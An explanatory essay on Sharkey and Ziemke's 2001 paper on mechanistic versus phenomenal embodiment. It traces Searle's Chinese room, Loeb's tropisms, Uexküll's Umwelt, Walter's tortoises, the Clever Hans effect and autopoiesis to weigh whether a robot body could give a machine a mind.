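# Sharkey and Ziemke on whether a robot body can give a machine a mind

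## How did Sharkey and Ziemke read the Chinese room and the robot reply?

Noel Sharkey and Tom Ziemke published *Mechanistic versus phenomenal embodiment: Can robot embodiment lead to strong AI?*, a paper on the philosophy of robotics, in *Cognitive Systems Research* in December 2001. Sharkey was a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield. Ziemke, who had finished his doctorate at Sheffield the year before, worked in the computer science department of the University of Skövde in Sweden. They ask whether a machine could have a mind if it had a body that could sense and act in the world. According to Baxter (2007), whose blog post *Mechanistic and Phenomenal Embodiment* summarises the paper, they compare two ways a mind might be embodied, either as the control mechanism of a machine that senses and acts or as a process of a living body. They conclude that robots built with the technology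 of the day could not have a mind in either way, but were still useful as models of animals.

### The room and the robot

The phrase "strong AI" comes from the American philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) distinguishes it from weak AI, the view that a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test their hypotheses precisely. He did not object to weak AI. Strong AI is the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands things and has other mental states, and that the program thereby explains how people do it. Sharkey and Ziemke work from a shorter definition that Searle gave in 1997, which Baxter quotes: "The implemented program, by itself, guarantees mental life." This version omits the claim about explanation and keeps only the claim that the program is sufficient for mental life.

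Searle's example in 1980 was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger will answer no, although that isn't in the story. Schank's program could do the same because it stored a representation of what people generally know about restaurants. According to Searle, supporters of strong AI took this to be real understanding.

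Searle argues against them by imagining himself locked in a room with a batch of writing in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those of the first purely by their shapes. Then he receives a third batch, with more rules that tell him which characters to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the characters he hands back answers, and the English rules the program. He eventually becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He is also given stories and questions in English, and his answers to those are equally good, but he understands the English stories and has no idea what the Chinese ones are about. Searle concludes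 that a computer running the program understands no more Chinese than he does, since he does everything the computer does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reconstructs the argument with two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that would make any system running it understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. The conclusion is that strong AI is false. The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper does understand Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still know no Chinese.

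The robot reply, which Searle heard at Yale, proposes putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera for seeing and with arms and legs. The program would run the robot so that it does something very like perceiving, walking about, hammering nails and eating. According to the reply, this robot would understand, unlike a computer on its own. The idea is attractive because most people know what a hamburger is from having seen and eaten one, and the computer in the original story has done neither.

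Searle replies that anyone who gives this answer has already conceded that cognition is more than the manipulation of formal symbols, since it adds causal relations with the outside world. He also reruns the thought experiment with himself in a room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors in the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this. He follows the rules as before and learns nothing about what the robot sees or does. In Searle's view, the robot has no mental states either and moves as it does because of its wiring and its program. He grants that people would readily, and reasonably, credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a human being and they knew nothing else about it. Once they learned that a formal program produced the behaviour, they would regard it as an "ingenious mechanical dummy".

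### Why the question was open again in 2001

In 1980 the robot in the robot reply was a thought experiment. By the end of the 1990s laboratories were building simple versions of it, and some researchers claimed that these machines could, at least in principle, have the understanding Searle had denied them.

In 1990 Stevan Harnad, the psychologist who edited the journal in which Searle's article appeared, gave the name "symbol grounding problem" to the question of how a machine's symbols could mean something to the machine itself, and not only to the people who program it or read its output. Ziemke described Harnad's solution in a 1999 chapter, *Rethinking Grounding*, from which Kyriacou (2001) reproduces long passages. The solution combines a symbol system with a neural network. The machine first forms iconic representations, which are analogue transforms of its sensor input. From these it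 extracts the features that stay constant from one encounter with a thing to the next, which gives it elementary symbols such as "horse" and "striped". It can then combine these two into "zebra", which is connected to the world because its parts are.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to do without most of the symbols. Ziemke and Sharkey (2001) trace his programme in *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals*, the longer companion article to the paper. In 1990 he proposed that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors. In 1991 he named two commitments, situatedness and embodiment. A situated robot deals with the here and now instead of abstract descriptions, and an embodied one has a physical body, so its actions immediately change what it senses. Ziemke and Sharkey illustrate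 his method with a robot that seeks light and avoids obstacles without a map of the room. One module drives it forward. A second overrides the first and turns the robot when a distance sensor detects an obstacle, and a third can override the second and turn it towards a light.

A robot of this kind still runs on rules that a designer chose. During the 1990s other researchers therefore let robots adjust their own control systems, usually neural networks, through learning or simulated evolution. Nobody had designed the resulting internal states by hand, and outside observers often could not understand them. This gave some support to the idea that the states had intrinsic meaning, or meaning for the robot itself. Ziemke and Sharkey list Harnad and Brooks among those who held that such systems could have intrinsic meaning, at least in theory.

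Ziemke had already expressed doubts in the 1999 chapter about a system by Terry Regier that learned to apply spatial labels to its input. He objected that even if the labels had a causal basis in the input, labelling did nothing for the system, and its meaning was "parasitic on the interpretation in our heads". He also found Brooks's physical grounding inadequate. In Kyriacou's paraphrase, it offers a way to connect an agent to its environment but does not ground the agent's behaviour or internal mechanisms.

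### The authors' Searle and Searle's own text

Sharkey and Ziemke treat Searle as both an ally and a critic of embodied AI, though mainly as an ally in the companion article. As they present it, his objection applies to programs cut off from the world, not to machines in general. On this view, purely computational systems lack intentionality (the property that mental states have of being about something) because their symbols have no causal connection to the things they supposedly represent. Searle complained that AI had "nothing to tell us about machines", and Ziemke and Sharkey take "machines" to mean physical systems causally connected to their environments. They add that he accused AI of dualism for believing that a program could be intelligent without a body, and did not attack its materialist belief that a machine could think.

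In *Are Robots Embodied?*, written while the 2001 paper was in press, Ziemke credits Searle with recommending that AI research work with physical machines that have some of the causal powers of living brains, "including perception, action and learning". Ziemke observes that robotics does approximately that, but at the end of the article he finds that Searle's critique still holds, and cites the forthcoming paper with Sharkey in support. Ziemke (2002) gives the plainest explanation in *On the epigenesis of meaning in robots and organisms*. A humanoid robot consists of hardware and one or more programs that control it. Each program, even if it is a neural network, is of exactly the kind that Searle thought incapable of intentionality, and Searle argued that putting such a program in a robot makes no difference.

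That last judgement is faithful to Searle, but Ziemke and Sharkey's account of why programs fail is less so. Searle's own explanation is that formal symbols have a syntax but no semantics. Ziemke and Sharkey in effect credit him with the idea behind his opponents' robot reply, that programs lack meaning because they lack the right causal links to the world. In the robot case, causal connections run from the world through the camera to the symbols, and from the symbols to the motors, and Searle still finds no intentionality there.

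Ziemke and Sharkey's charge of dualism is Searle's with a different emphasis. Searle writes that strong AI makes sense only on the assumption that, where the mind is concerned, the brain doesn't matter. Ziemke and Sharkey make this point about the body instead. Searle compares the mind's dependence on biochemistry to that of lactation or photosynthesis, and he thinks a computer lacks whatever brain tissue does to produce thought. Interaction with an environment plays no part in his objection. His "machines", likewise, are brains and anything with the same causal powers, a much narrower class than physical systems with sensors.

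In his 2002 article, Ziemke writes that, for Searle, programs lack a number of causal powers, "including perception, action and learning". In the sentence that comes closest to this, Searle says that a human being can understand English because of a certain biological structure, which is causally capable of producing perception, action, understanding and learning. These are effects of the causal power, which is the brain's capacity to produce them. Searle doesn't claim to know what that capacity consists in.

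"Perception" can mean two things here. If it means the mental state of seeing something, then on Searle's view a robot with a camera doesn't have it, and Ziemke is right that it is missing. But then installing a camera can't supply it, and the supposed advice to build robots with sensors loses its basis. If "perception" means taking in signals through a sensor, a robot has it, but Searle's answer to the robot reply is that such signals contribute nothing to understanding. He couldn't then have counted it among the powers whose absence explains why programs fail. So the two statements can be reconciled only on the first meaning, and on that meaning Searle isn't endorsing robotics. Ziemke seems half aware of this. In *Are Robots Embodied?* he puts "perceive", "act" and "learn" in inverted commas when he applies them to robots, and in 2002 he allows only that a robot has "some form of" the causal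 powers before concluding that the Chinese room applies to it anyway. The misreading doesn't undermine his conclusion, which depends only on Searle's rejection of the robot reply.

The title of the 2001 paper uses "strong AI" in a similarly loose way. In Searle's sense, strong AI is a thesis about programs alone, so no robot body could lead to it, and if a mind required a body, the thesis would be false. The title makes better sense if "strong AI" means building actual minds, which is how Ziemke explains the term in 2002. Searle did not think that project was impossible. He thought that an artefact with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could think, and he left it as an empirical question whether some other chemistry would work. He resisted calling the project strong AI because a label that covers whatever artificially produces cognition no longer names a testable claim.

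Searle's argument therefore supports only part of Sharkey and Ziemke's case. They can use it to argue against minds in robots that run on programs, but they turn to biology for the claim that a mind needs a living, self-maintaining body.

### Harnad's disagreement

Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, accepts the Chinese room as an argument against programs but denies that it proves as much as Searle thinks. He restates strong AI as computationalism, the theory that mental states are just computational states. Computational states don't depend on the hardware, so if running a program gives one machine a mental state, it must give the same state to every other machine that runs it. Searle runs the program in the room, yet he can report that he understands no Chinese. Harnad thinks this refutes computationalism by showing that a system that understands must be more than a running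 program. A running program could still be part of such a system, and he expects the rest to include the capacities of a robot, which connect symbols to the things they are about.

If Harnad has the logic of the argument right, then Searle's answer to the robot reply is weaker than his original case. The original works because Searle can do everything the computer does, but he can't do everything the robot does. A camera turns light into electrical signals without executing a program, so nobody can do its work by following rules in English. The man in the robot's head replaces only the computer, so his failure to understand is evidence only about the computer. Searle also can't reuse his answer to the systems reply, that the man could memorise the rules, because the camera and motors would still be outside the man's head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports a related objection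 that the philosopher Jerry Fodor made in 1980. He argued that a man inside the robot is the wrong sort of causal link between symbols and the world, which doesn't show that every causal link would fail.

The step from "the program doesn't understand" to "the robot doesn't understand" therefore needs an argument that Searle's thought experiment doesn't supply, though this doesn't prove that a robot would understand anything. Harnad accepts that no test of behaviour guarantees a mind, and by 2012, according to the same entry, he was arguing that a robot with well-grounded symbols might still lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding. Ziemke (2002) acknowledges in a single sentence that Harnad and the linguist Jordan Zlatev disagree with Searle about robots, but he offers no rebuttal and goes on to a separate argument about how robot bodies differ from living ones. The case against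 robot minds has to rest mostly on that second argument, which he and Sharkey had worked on for several years.

### The series of articles

Sharkey and Ziemke began this work in 1998 with a long article in the journal *Connection Science*, "A consideration of the biological and psychological foundations of autonomous robotics", on how the embodiment of living systems differs from that of non-living ones and what this implies for cognition in artefacts. Their chapter *Life, Mind, and Robots* appeared in a volume of revised papers from a workshop on hybrid neural systems, held in Denver in December 1998 and published by Springer in 2000. The chapter contrasts Harnad's kind of solution, a symbol system connected to the world by a neural network, with an approach to embodied cognition that grew out of biology and the study of animal behaviour. Like the 2001 paper, it concludes that present-day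 robots cannot have minds like those of animals but make useful scientific models.

The companion article appeared in the journal *Semiotica* in 2001. At 46 pages, it is nearly four times as long as the paper in *Cognitive Systems Research*. In it, Sharkey and Ziemke address students of signs and ask whether anything can be a sign for a robot. In the 2000 chapter, they had used the terms "Loebian" and "Uexküllian", after the biologists Jacques Loeb and Jakob von Uexküll, for what they called mechanistic and phenomenal embodiment in the December paper.

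## What are mechanistic and phenomenal embodiment?

Mechanistic embodiment, in Sharkey and Ziemke's definition as quoted by Baxter, is the view that cognition lies in "the control architecture of a sensing and acting machine". The control architecture is whatever links the sensors to the motors, whether nerves or wires, and on this view the agent is nothing more than that. The agent has no separate stock of symbols or representations, so Harnad's problem of how symbols get their meaning doesn't arise. Phenomenal embodiment is the view that cognition is "an intrinsic part of a living body", a process of that body, and that the living creature has a subjective world.

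Both views go back to biologists working around the start of the twentieth century. After Darwin, comparative psychologists stopped drawing a sharp line between humans and other species, and some credited even invertebrates with human-like mental qualities. According to Ziemke and Sharkey, Jacques Loeb (1859–1924) and Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) were unhappy with this. Each wanted to explain an animal's behaviour from its biology, but they disagreed about what the biology had to include.

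### Loeb's forced movements

Loeb's main example was an animal that moves towards light. His explanation in *Forced Movements, Tropisms, and Animal Conduct* (1918) starts from the symmetry of the body. An insect's two eyes contain the same light-sensitive chemicals, and nerves connect each eye through the brain to the muscles. When light comes from one side, the chemical reactions run faster in the eye nearer to it. The muscles connected to that eye tense more strongly, and the insect's next steps turn it towards the light. Once it faces the light, both eyes receive the same amount, the muscles pull equally, and the insect goes straight.

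Loeb supported this with experiments. Insects with one eye painted black moved in circles, and the circles were smaller when the light on the open eye was brighter. An animal placed at the same distance from two equal lights moved along the line midway between them. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Jacques Loeb* describes an earlier test in which he offered caterpillars a choice of light or food, and they went to the light and starved.

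He called these responses tropisms, the botanists' word for the way a plant bends towards a window, because he thought that plants and animals worked alike in this respect. He saw apparent will or purpose in an animal as forced movement. He left out sensation because nobody knew anything about the sensations of lower animals or could measure them, so there was "at present no place for them in science". This rule about method doesn't imply that animals feel nothing. The definition of mechanistic embodiment goes further by equating cognition with the control mechanism.

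Loeb thought the best proof of his theory would be a machine that behaved the same way, and the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. had built one by 1915. It was a box on three wheels, about three feet long, with two light-sensitive selenium cells behind lenses. Light on either cell started the driving motor. Light on only one cell also turned the steering wheel, which brought the shaded cell round into the light. The box would follow a hand torch around a room. Loeb concluded that there was no more reason to attribute sensation to a light-seeking lower animal than to Hammond's machine. Although the machine shows that something can seek light without sensation, it doesn't show that a moth has none, because the same movement can have different causes in a moth and a box.

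### Combining simple responses

The other source that Sharkey and Ziemke name for mechanistic embodiment is Charles Sherrington, the British physiologist who studied reflexes in *The Integrative Action of the Nervous System* (1906). A single tropism accounts for very little of what an animal does, and Loeb himself doubted that a whole animal's behaviour could be worked out by adding up the reflexes of its parts, since the parts inhibit one another when they are connected. An account of how simple responses combine was still missing. In 1940 the zoologists Gottfried Fraenkel and Donald Gunn proposed that much animal behaviour is "a combination of taxes working together and in opposition", as quoted by Baxter. A taxis, which Loeb would have called a tropism, is the movement of a free-moving animal towards or away from a stimulus. Sharkey and Ziemke thought that Fraenkel and Gunn's idea "heralded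 behaviour-based robotics", the approach associated with Brooks.

William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built machines that combined responses in this way. He made the first two of his electronic tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, between 1948 and December 1949, when he showed them to the press. Each had two motors, two vacuum tubes in place of a nervous system, and two receptors. One receptor was a photocell that turned with the steering, so it always pointed in the direction the driving wheel was heading. The other was an electrical contact that closed when the shell touched something or the tortoise tilted on a slope.

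*The first biologically inspired robots* (Holland, 2003) prints operating notes from about 1960 that explain how these parts produced the behaviour. In the dark, a tortoise drove at half speed while its steering kept rotating, so it crossed the floor in loops. When the photocell picked up a moderate light, the steering stopped and the tortoise drove on at full speed. Its wheel was usually a little off line, so it drifted away from the light, lost it, began scanning again and set off on a better heading. Close to the lamp, the light was bright enough to restart the steering, and the tortoise veered away. If it hit an obstacle, its amplifier turned into an oscillator, and it butted, turned and recoiled about once a second, unable to respond to light until the shell swung free.

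A bright light in the hutch repelled the tortoise while its batteries were charged and attracted it when they ran low, so it went in to recharge. The surviving film is poor evidence of how well this worked. It shows Elsie heading straight for the hutch, but Holland thinks someone had almost certainly disabled the steering to get a straight path.

Ziemke and Sharkey present Walter's tortoises as a mixture of Loeb's tropisms and Sherrington's reflexes. They acknowledge that Walter doesn't mention Loeb explicitly in his book, and they infer the influence largely from his references to positive and negative tropisms. Walter himself traced the idea to a wartime conversation with the psychologist Kenneth Craik, when both men were thinking about goal-seeking missiles and scanning. The tortoises also steered differently from Loeb's animals, which passed between two equal lights because the light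 in their two eyes balanced. A tortoise had a single eye that swept the room and found one light before the other, so it went to one of them first and might leave for the other when the first became too bright. Loeb's kind of explanation still applies to the tortoises, because every movement follows from the stimulus and the state of the circuit, with no need to mention what the tortoise wants.

The same kind of explanation applies to Brooks's robots. Ziemke and Sharkey's example has three modules, for driving forward, avoiding obstacles and seeking light. The modules run in parallel, and a fixed ranking determines which of them controls the wheels. In a dark, empty room, the first module controls them and the robot drives straight ahead. When a distance sensor detects a wall, the second module overrides the first and turns the robot until the wall is out of range. When the light sensor detects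 a lamp, the third module overrides either of the others and turns the robot towards the lamp, even if a wall is in the way.

Walter's tortoises had the reverse ranking and ignored light while touching an obstacle. If a box stood in front of the lamp, a tortoise would work its way round the box or push it aside and then go back to seeking the light, so avoiding obstacles helped it reach the lamp. The three-module robot, if it followed its ranking strictly, would keep turning back towards the lamp and the box. In both cases an observer may see a machine that explores, takes care not to get stuck and likes light, but the designer has only connected sensors to motors and decided which connection takes priority.

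### Uexküll's tick

Uexküll complained that the mechanists had put together an animal's sensory and motor organs "like so many parts of a machine" and had ignored their real functions of perceiving and acting. He criticised Loeb in particular for overlooking the subject that perceives and acts. In Uexküll's terms, an animal's Umwelt consists of its perceptual world, which is everything it perceives, and its effector world, which is everything it does.

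In *Does a robot have an Umwelt?*, Emmeche (2001) describes an animal's Umwelt as the parts of its surroundings that its senses pick out according to its needs, as the animal experiences them. The word is easily confused with "environment", but Emmeche distinguishes the Umwelt from the animal's habitat, which an outside observer can describe, and from its niche, which is its species' function in an ecosystem. The Umwelt is also narrower than the mind, because much mental activity never appears in the world the animal experiences.

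Uexküll's best-known example is a tick hanging motionless on a branch. When a mammal passes, butyric acid from its skin glands reaches the tick, which drops. If the tick lands on the mammal, the touch of hair makes it crawl about. When it reaches the skin, the warmth makes it bore in and drink blood. Uexküll called each loop of cue and action a functional circle. Here each action leads to the next cue, since the drop brings the tick to the hair and the crawling brings it to the skin. The tick responds to only three of the hundreds of stimuli a mammal gives off. It may encounter the mammal as three different things in turn rather than as one thing. Uexküll thought having so few cues was useful because it made the tick's actions certain.

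A mechanist could accept nearly all of this. As Ziemke and Sharkey point out, Uexküll admitted that the tick shows three successive reflexes, and that an observer can demonstrate the physical or chemical stimulus for each. But he insisted that the reflexes belong to a single whole, a subject, for which the stimuli are signs. Someone who studied butyric acid only as a chemical would miss that it means something to the tick.

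Responding to only three stimuli out of hundreds isn't enough to show that the tick is a subject. Walter's robot tortoises also responded to only a few features of their surroundings, because he fitted their photocells with a mask that blocked ordinary overhead room lights. If the tick is a subject and the tortoise is not, the reason has to be that the cues matter to the tick because it has needs of its own.

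Uexküll's explanation of what makes living things special is hard to accept today because he wrote that living tissue has a "specific" life-energy in addition to physical energy. This sounds like vitalism, the doctrine that life depends on some non-material force. Ziemke and Sharkey say that his view should not be considered vitalist, though they also report the life-energy passage. Emmeche grants that a vitalist reading is possible and reconstructs the view as "qualitative organicism". In this version, organisms contain no mysterious forces, but they have properties, including experiences, that physics and chemistry cannot fully account for. Phenomenal embodiment needs only this milder version, which still treats animal experience as a fact, something Loeb would not have allowed into science.

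Sharkey and Ziemke also cite a more recent source, *The Embodied Mind* (1991) by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, which describes cognition as "embodied action". In the passage that Baxter reproduces from the paper, this means that cognition depends on the kinds of experience that come from having a body with particular abilities to sense and move, and that these abilities belong to a wider biological, psychological and cultural context. Uexküll had similarly pointed out that the things a dog treats as seats may be quite different from the ones people sit on. Brooks, who had read Uexküll, argued in 1986 that each kind of robot would also have its own perceptual world, depending on its sensors. A program's description of a chair as something to sit on would mean nothing to a robot on wheels.

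This account of embodied action does not require the body to be alive. Ziemke traces that requirement to Uexküll and to later work on the biology of cognition by Varela and Humberto Maturana. A robot with cameras and wheels can sense and move, so the account excludes it only if it has no experience, and whether it has any is the point in dispute.

### Where the two views part

On both views, behaviour arises from an organism and its environment continuously acting on each other. In their 1998 article, Sharkey and Ziemke had already asked how a many-celled body holds together and how it is bound to its surroundings. In the companion article, Ziemke and Sharkey judge that Uexküll and the mechanists are closer to each other than either is to the AI of the 1950s to 1980s, which separated internal representations from the external world. Craik belongs on both sides of that divide, since he helped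 to inspire the tortoises and was perhaps the first to suggest that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads.

The disagreement is about whether there is a subject for whom things matter. The layout of a control system doesn't settle it, since Ziemke and Sharkey trace the three-module robot back to Loeb through Fraenkel and Gunn but also say each module resembles one of Uexküll's functional circles. It also isn't enough that a creature's response changes with its internal state, as an animal's response to food changes with hunger, because the robot tortoise's response to its hutch changed with its battery charge.

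Baxter writes that the two kinds of embodiment lie at opposite ends of a continuum. Theories can be ranked this way by how much they add to physics and chemistry, from Loeb, through biologists who accept irreducible properties of life but leave out experience, to Emmeche's version of Uexküll. The continuum works less well for bodies. An Umwelt can be richer or poorer, but even the tick's, with its three cues, is an Umwelt, and a hundred more sensors would not in themselves give a robot tortoise one. Both descriptions can also be true of the same animal, as Uexküll accepted when he granted that the tick has reflexes, so they aren't opposites. If they were the ends of a single scale, engineers could hope to get from the tortoise to the tick by gradual improvement. But better sensors and more modules bring a robot no closer if the difference is whether there is a subject at all, unless they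 somehow produce one.

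## Why did they conclude that a robot body is not enough?

Sharkey and Ziemke distinguish strong embodiment, in which a robot would have a mind in the way an animal does, from weak embodiment, in which a robot is only a model of an animal and researchers treat it as if it had a mind. According to Baxter, they reject strong embodiment for the robots of 2001. They argue against mechanistic embodiment on the grounds that the goals people see in a robot's behaviour exist only for the people watching, and against phenomenal embodiment on the grounds that a robot doesn't have a living body.

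### The clever AutoHans error

Sharkey and Ziemke call the mistake of reading goals into a robot the "clever AutoHans error", after a horse that became famous in Berlin in 1904. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot, and his owner, Mr von Osten, believed he could count, read, do sums and name musical notes. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, describes the tests that showed otherwise. He put cards with numbers in front of the horse so that nobody else could see them, and Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 when they repeated each sum with the answer known.

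Tests with large blinders showed that Hans needed to see the questioner. He was right 6% of the time when he certainly couldn't see the questioner and 89% when he could. Pfungst then noticed that people leaned forward slightly after asking a question, to watch the horse's foot, and that Hans took this as the signal to start tapping. When Hans reached the right number, they unintentionally jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. Once Pfungst knew the signals, he could make Hans tap any number. When Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20.

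The robot in Sharkey and Ziemke's comparison is much like the Brooks-style light-seeker described earlier. As Baxter retells the argument, talk of the robot's likes and fears goes too far, and even the plainer descriptions "light-following" and "obstacle-avoiding" have meaning only for the observer, because the researcher decided what the behaviour was for. Sharkey and Ziemke had already warned, in the abstract of *A Consideration of the Biological and Psychological Foundations of Autonomous Robotics*, against "wishful attributions" that credit a robot with more than the evidence supports.

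The argument can be set out like this:

- A robot has a mind by virtue of its control mechanism only if its behaviour has some meaning for the robot itself.
- The goals in a robot's behaviour belong to the observers who describe it and the designer who planned it.
- So the behaviour has no meaning for the robot, and the robot has no mind.

Hans supports this only in part. He couldn't do arithmetic, but the tapping wasn't meaningless to him. The questioner rewarded correct answers with bread, carrots or sometimes sugar. When Hans wore the blinders, he strained to see the questioner, and he raved and tore at the lines when people tried to tie him, which he had never done before. As far as Pfungst could tell, Hans never looked at the things he was supposed to be counting. The head movements mattered to him, presumably because stopping at the right moment brought food. His admirers were right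 that the tapping meant something to him, though they misunderstood what it meant. By analogy, light might mean something to the robot that observers have misunderstood. Sharkey and Ziemke need the stronger conclusion that it means nothing to the robot.

The two cases also differ in what the observer contributes. Hans failed when nobody he could see knew the answer, whereas the robot will find the lamp in an empty laboratory. Ziemke and Sharkey accept in the companion article that this sort of robot runs independently of any observer once someone has switched it on. The designer still had a purpose for the robot, but that doesn't rule out the robot having one too. Von Osten trained Hans for his own purposes, and Hans still had an interest in the carrots.

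Robots can have rewards, just as the horse Hans did. In robot learning, as Ziemke and Sharkey explain, a reward is just any stimulus that makes the response before it more likely, and engineers can easily supply one. The obvious remaining difference is that Hans was an animal that had to eat.

A robot cricket in the companion article shows the same difference more clearly than Hans does, because here an animal and a robot do the same thing. Female crickets walk towards a male's song to mate. In 1998 Henrik Lund, Barbara Webb and John Hallam reported on a small wheeled robot that also drove towards the song. Ziemke and Sharkey remark that nobody would suggest the robot did this to mate. The song has a similar effect on both, but for the cricket the response is part of what Uexküll called its "life-task", and the robot has no such task unless an observer gives it one. The example also shows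 that the argument against mechanistic embodiment needs an account of why crickets have life-tasks and robots don't. Without one, the AutoHans error only gives us good reason to distrust what people say about robots.

### Living bodies and assembled ones

Sharkey and Ziemke's account comes from biology. Uexküll had contrasted a pocket watch with a triton, a kind of newt. A watchmaker makes the hands, springs and wheels first and then fits them to a common centrepiece. A newt starts as a single cell, which develops into an early embryo and then grows one organ bud after another. He added that a machine follows rules that people built into it and only people can change, so a damaged machine can't repair itself. An organism contains its own rule, along with the living material it needs to make repairs.

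The Chilean biologists Maturana and Varela developed a similar distinction from the late 1960s onwards, apparently without knowing Uexküll's work. They called living things autopoietic, or self-producing. A thermostat keeps the temperature constant, whereas an autopoietic system keeps its own organisation constant, meaning the relations among its parts that make it the kind of thing it is, even as the parts are replaced. A cell, for example, constantly breaks down and replaces its molecules through processes that those molecules carry out.

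Cars and robots are allopoietic, which means they produce something other than themselves. Their parts are made by outside processes, in a factory or workshop. A car engine, for example, turns fuel into motion but doesn't make new pistons. Maturana and Varela concluded that such machines aren't truly autonomous, because the changes they go through serve to produce something else.

Growth and self-maintenance usually go together, but a body could maintain itself without having grown. If a chemist assembled a newt molecule by molecule, it would still breathe, feed and heal, and by Maturana and Varela's definition it would be alive. How a body came about therefore seems less important than what it does now, and in the 2001 paper Baxter describes self-maintenance as more important than growth.

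Ziemke and Sharkey connect this to minds through an idea from Thure von Uexküll, Jakob's son, who also studied signs. An organism takes in what it can use from its surroundings and gets rid of what it no longer needs, so it can be right or wrong about a sign. If it treats something as food and manages to assimilate it, it has interpreted the sign correctly, without needing an outside judge. A robot assimilates nothing, so only a designer or an observer can say whether it has succeeded. In his 2002 article, Ziemke credits autopoietic systems with a natural form of "aboutness" because they exchange material with their environment to survive.

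The full argument against strong phenomenal embodiment then looks like this:

- A signal has meaning for a system only if the system has needs of its own, so that its response can go well or badly for it.
- Only a system that maintains itself has needs of its own.
- Robots do not maintain themselves.
- So signals have no meaning for a robot, and it has no subjective world.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that only self-maintaining systems have needs. That claim has some merit, because a cell that can no longer take in nutrients falls apart, whereas a robot tortoise with a flat battery will probably work as before if someone charges it a year later. The tortoise needed electricity only to do what Walter had built it to do.

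The cricket example is a problem for this argument, though. A cricket can keep itself alive without mating, so its interest in the song can't come from self-maintenance. Ziemke and Sharkey seem to have noticed this, because they write that the behaviour is meaningful for the cricket "(or its species)". But a species isn't an organism with a metabolism and a point of view. To explain their example, they would have to count reproduction, or a history of natural selection, as another source of needs. That would make it harder to dismiss robots whose behaviour also came from a process of selection.

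### Robots that learn and evolve

The companion article describes several of the many such robots that existed by the late 1990s. In one of Ziemke's own experiments, a robot had to approach objects inside a circle and avoid identical objects outside it. It could sense the boundary line only while crossing it, so it had to keep track of where it was by changing its internal state. Phil Husbands and colleagues evolved control networks for a robot that had to approach a white paper triangle and avoid rectangles. The networks often used just two pixels of the camera image, and their solutions were hard to analyse and not ones the experimenters would have chosen. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved a predator robot and a prey robot together, selecting them only by how long the predator took to touch the prey. In some runs the predator evolved to watch the prey and attack only when it had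 a realistic chance of catching it.

If the trouble with robots is that they follow somebody else's rules, these machines seem to avoid it, at least partly. Ziemke and Sharkey concede that such a robot's reactions depend on its own history, which Uexküll thought impossible for a machine, and that its internal signals are often unreadable to anyone else. They also concede that some control systems develop outwards from a single mechanism that divides itself into specialised parts, a little like the newt. They are willing to say that a robot that deals with its environment on its own has a degree of "epistemic autonomy", a phrase they take from Erich Prem.

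They reply that the process still "starts and ends with a bunch of physical parts and a computer program". A human being decides what the robot should learn, starts the process and judges the result. In *Are Robots Embodied?*, Ziemke applies this to the most impressive case then available, the robot bodies that Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved in 2000. The designs evolved inside a computer, and the winning ones then had to be built. Although the designs had perhaps developed as a newt does, the robots were still put together like watches, and their bodies could no longer change once built.

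That is a fair description of the experiments, but it doesn't show why the designer's role should matter so much. Crickets didn't choose to be attracted to the song either; they evolved that attraction through natural selection. Natural selection isn't a person with a task in mind, but selection among robots doesn't need a judge either. Ziemke and Sharkey mention a thought experiment by Valentino Braitenberg in which robots drive around on a table top. Every so often someone picks one up at random, makes a slightly inaccurate copy and puts both back. Robots that fall off the edge leave no more copies, so the population gets better at staying on the table. The person making the copies never has to decide which robot is good. Ziemke and Sharkey could answer that no individual robot is any worse off for falling. This is plausible, but it repeats the claim about self-maintenance and doesn't depend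 on the designer's role.

Sharkey and Ziemke also reply that a robot's body is unlike an animal's. Much of this research adapted only the control network, as if it were a nervous system that could work equally well in any body with suitable connections. An animal's nerve cells are living parts of the organism, and its brain uses a constant stream of signals from muscles and joints to form a sense of the body as the centre of its world. The parts of a robot's body affect one another only mechanically, apart from the sensors and motors connected to the program. This is a strong objection to the idea that a robot would experience the world as an animal does, but a weaker reason to think that a robot could have no experience at all. Engineers could also meet part of the objection by putting more sensors inside the body.

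Ziemke and Sharkey finally make a much broader claim, that nobody can put autonomy into a system that doesn't already have it. They argue that development preserves an organism's autonomy but doesn't create it, so trying to make a robot autonomous through artificial development is "doomed to fail". (In *Are Robots Embodied?*, Ziemke says only that the attempt "seems to be" doomed.) Taken literally, the claim can't be right, since the first living cells presumably arose from chemicals that weren't alive. It is more defensible if it means only that training a control program won't turn an allopoietic machine into an autopoietic one.

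### Models of animals and artificial organisms

Baxter reports that Sharkey and Ziemke concluded that strong embodiment is "not in principle possible for robotics using current technologies". This sounds contradictory, because what is impossible in principle shouldn't depend on the date. Ziemke's 2002 article, which discusses Jordan Zlatev's idea of a robot raised like a child, helps to explain it. Ziemke argues there that robots can't develop intrinsic meaning "as long as they are allopoietic machines" controlled by computer programs. Faster computers and better cameras make no difference to such a robot. Whether people could build a different type of machine is a separate question, and Ziemke says plainly that artificial minds may be possible.

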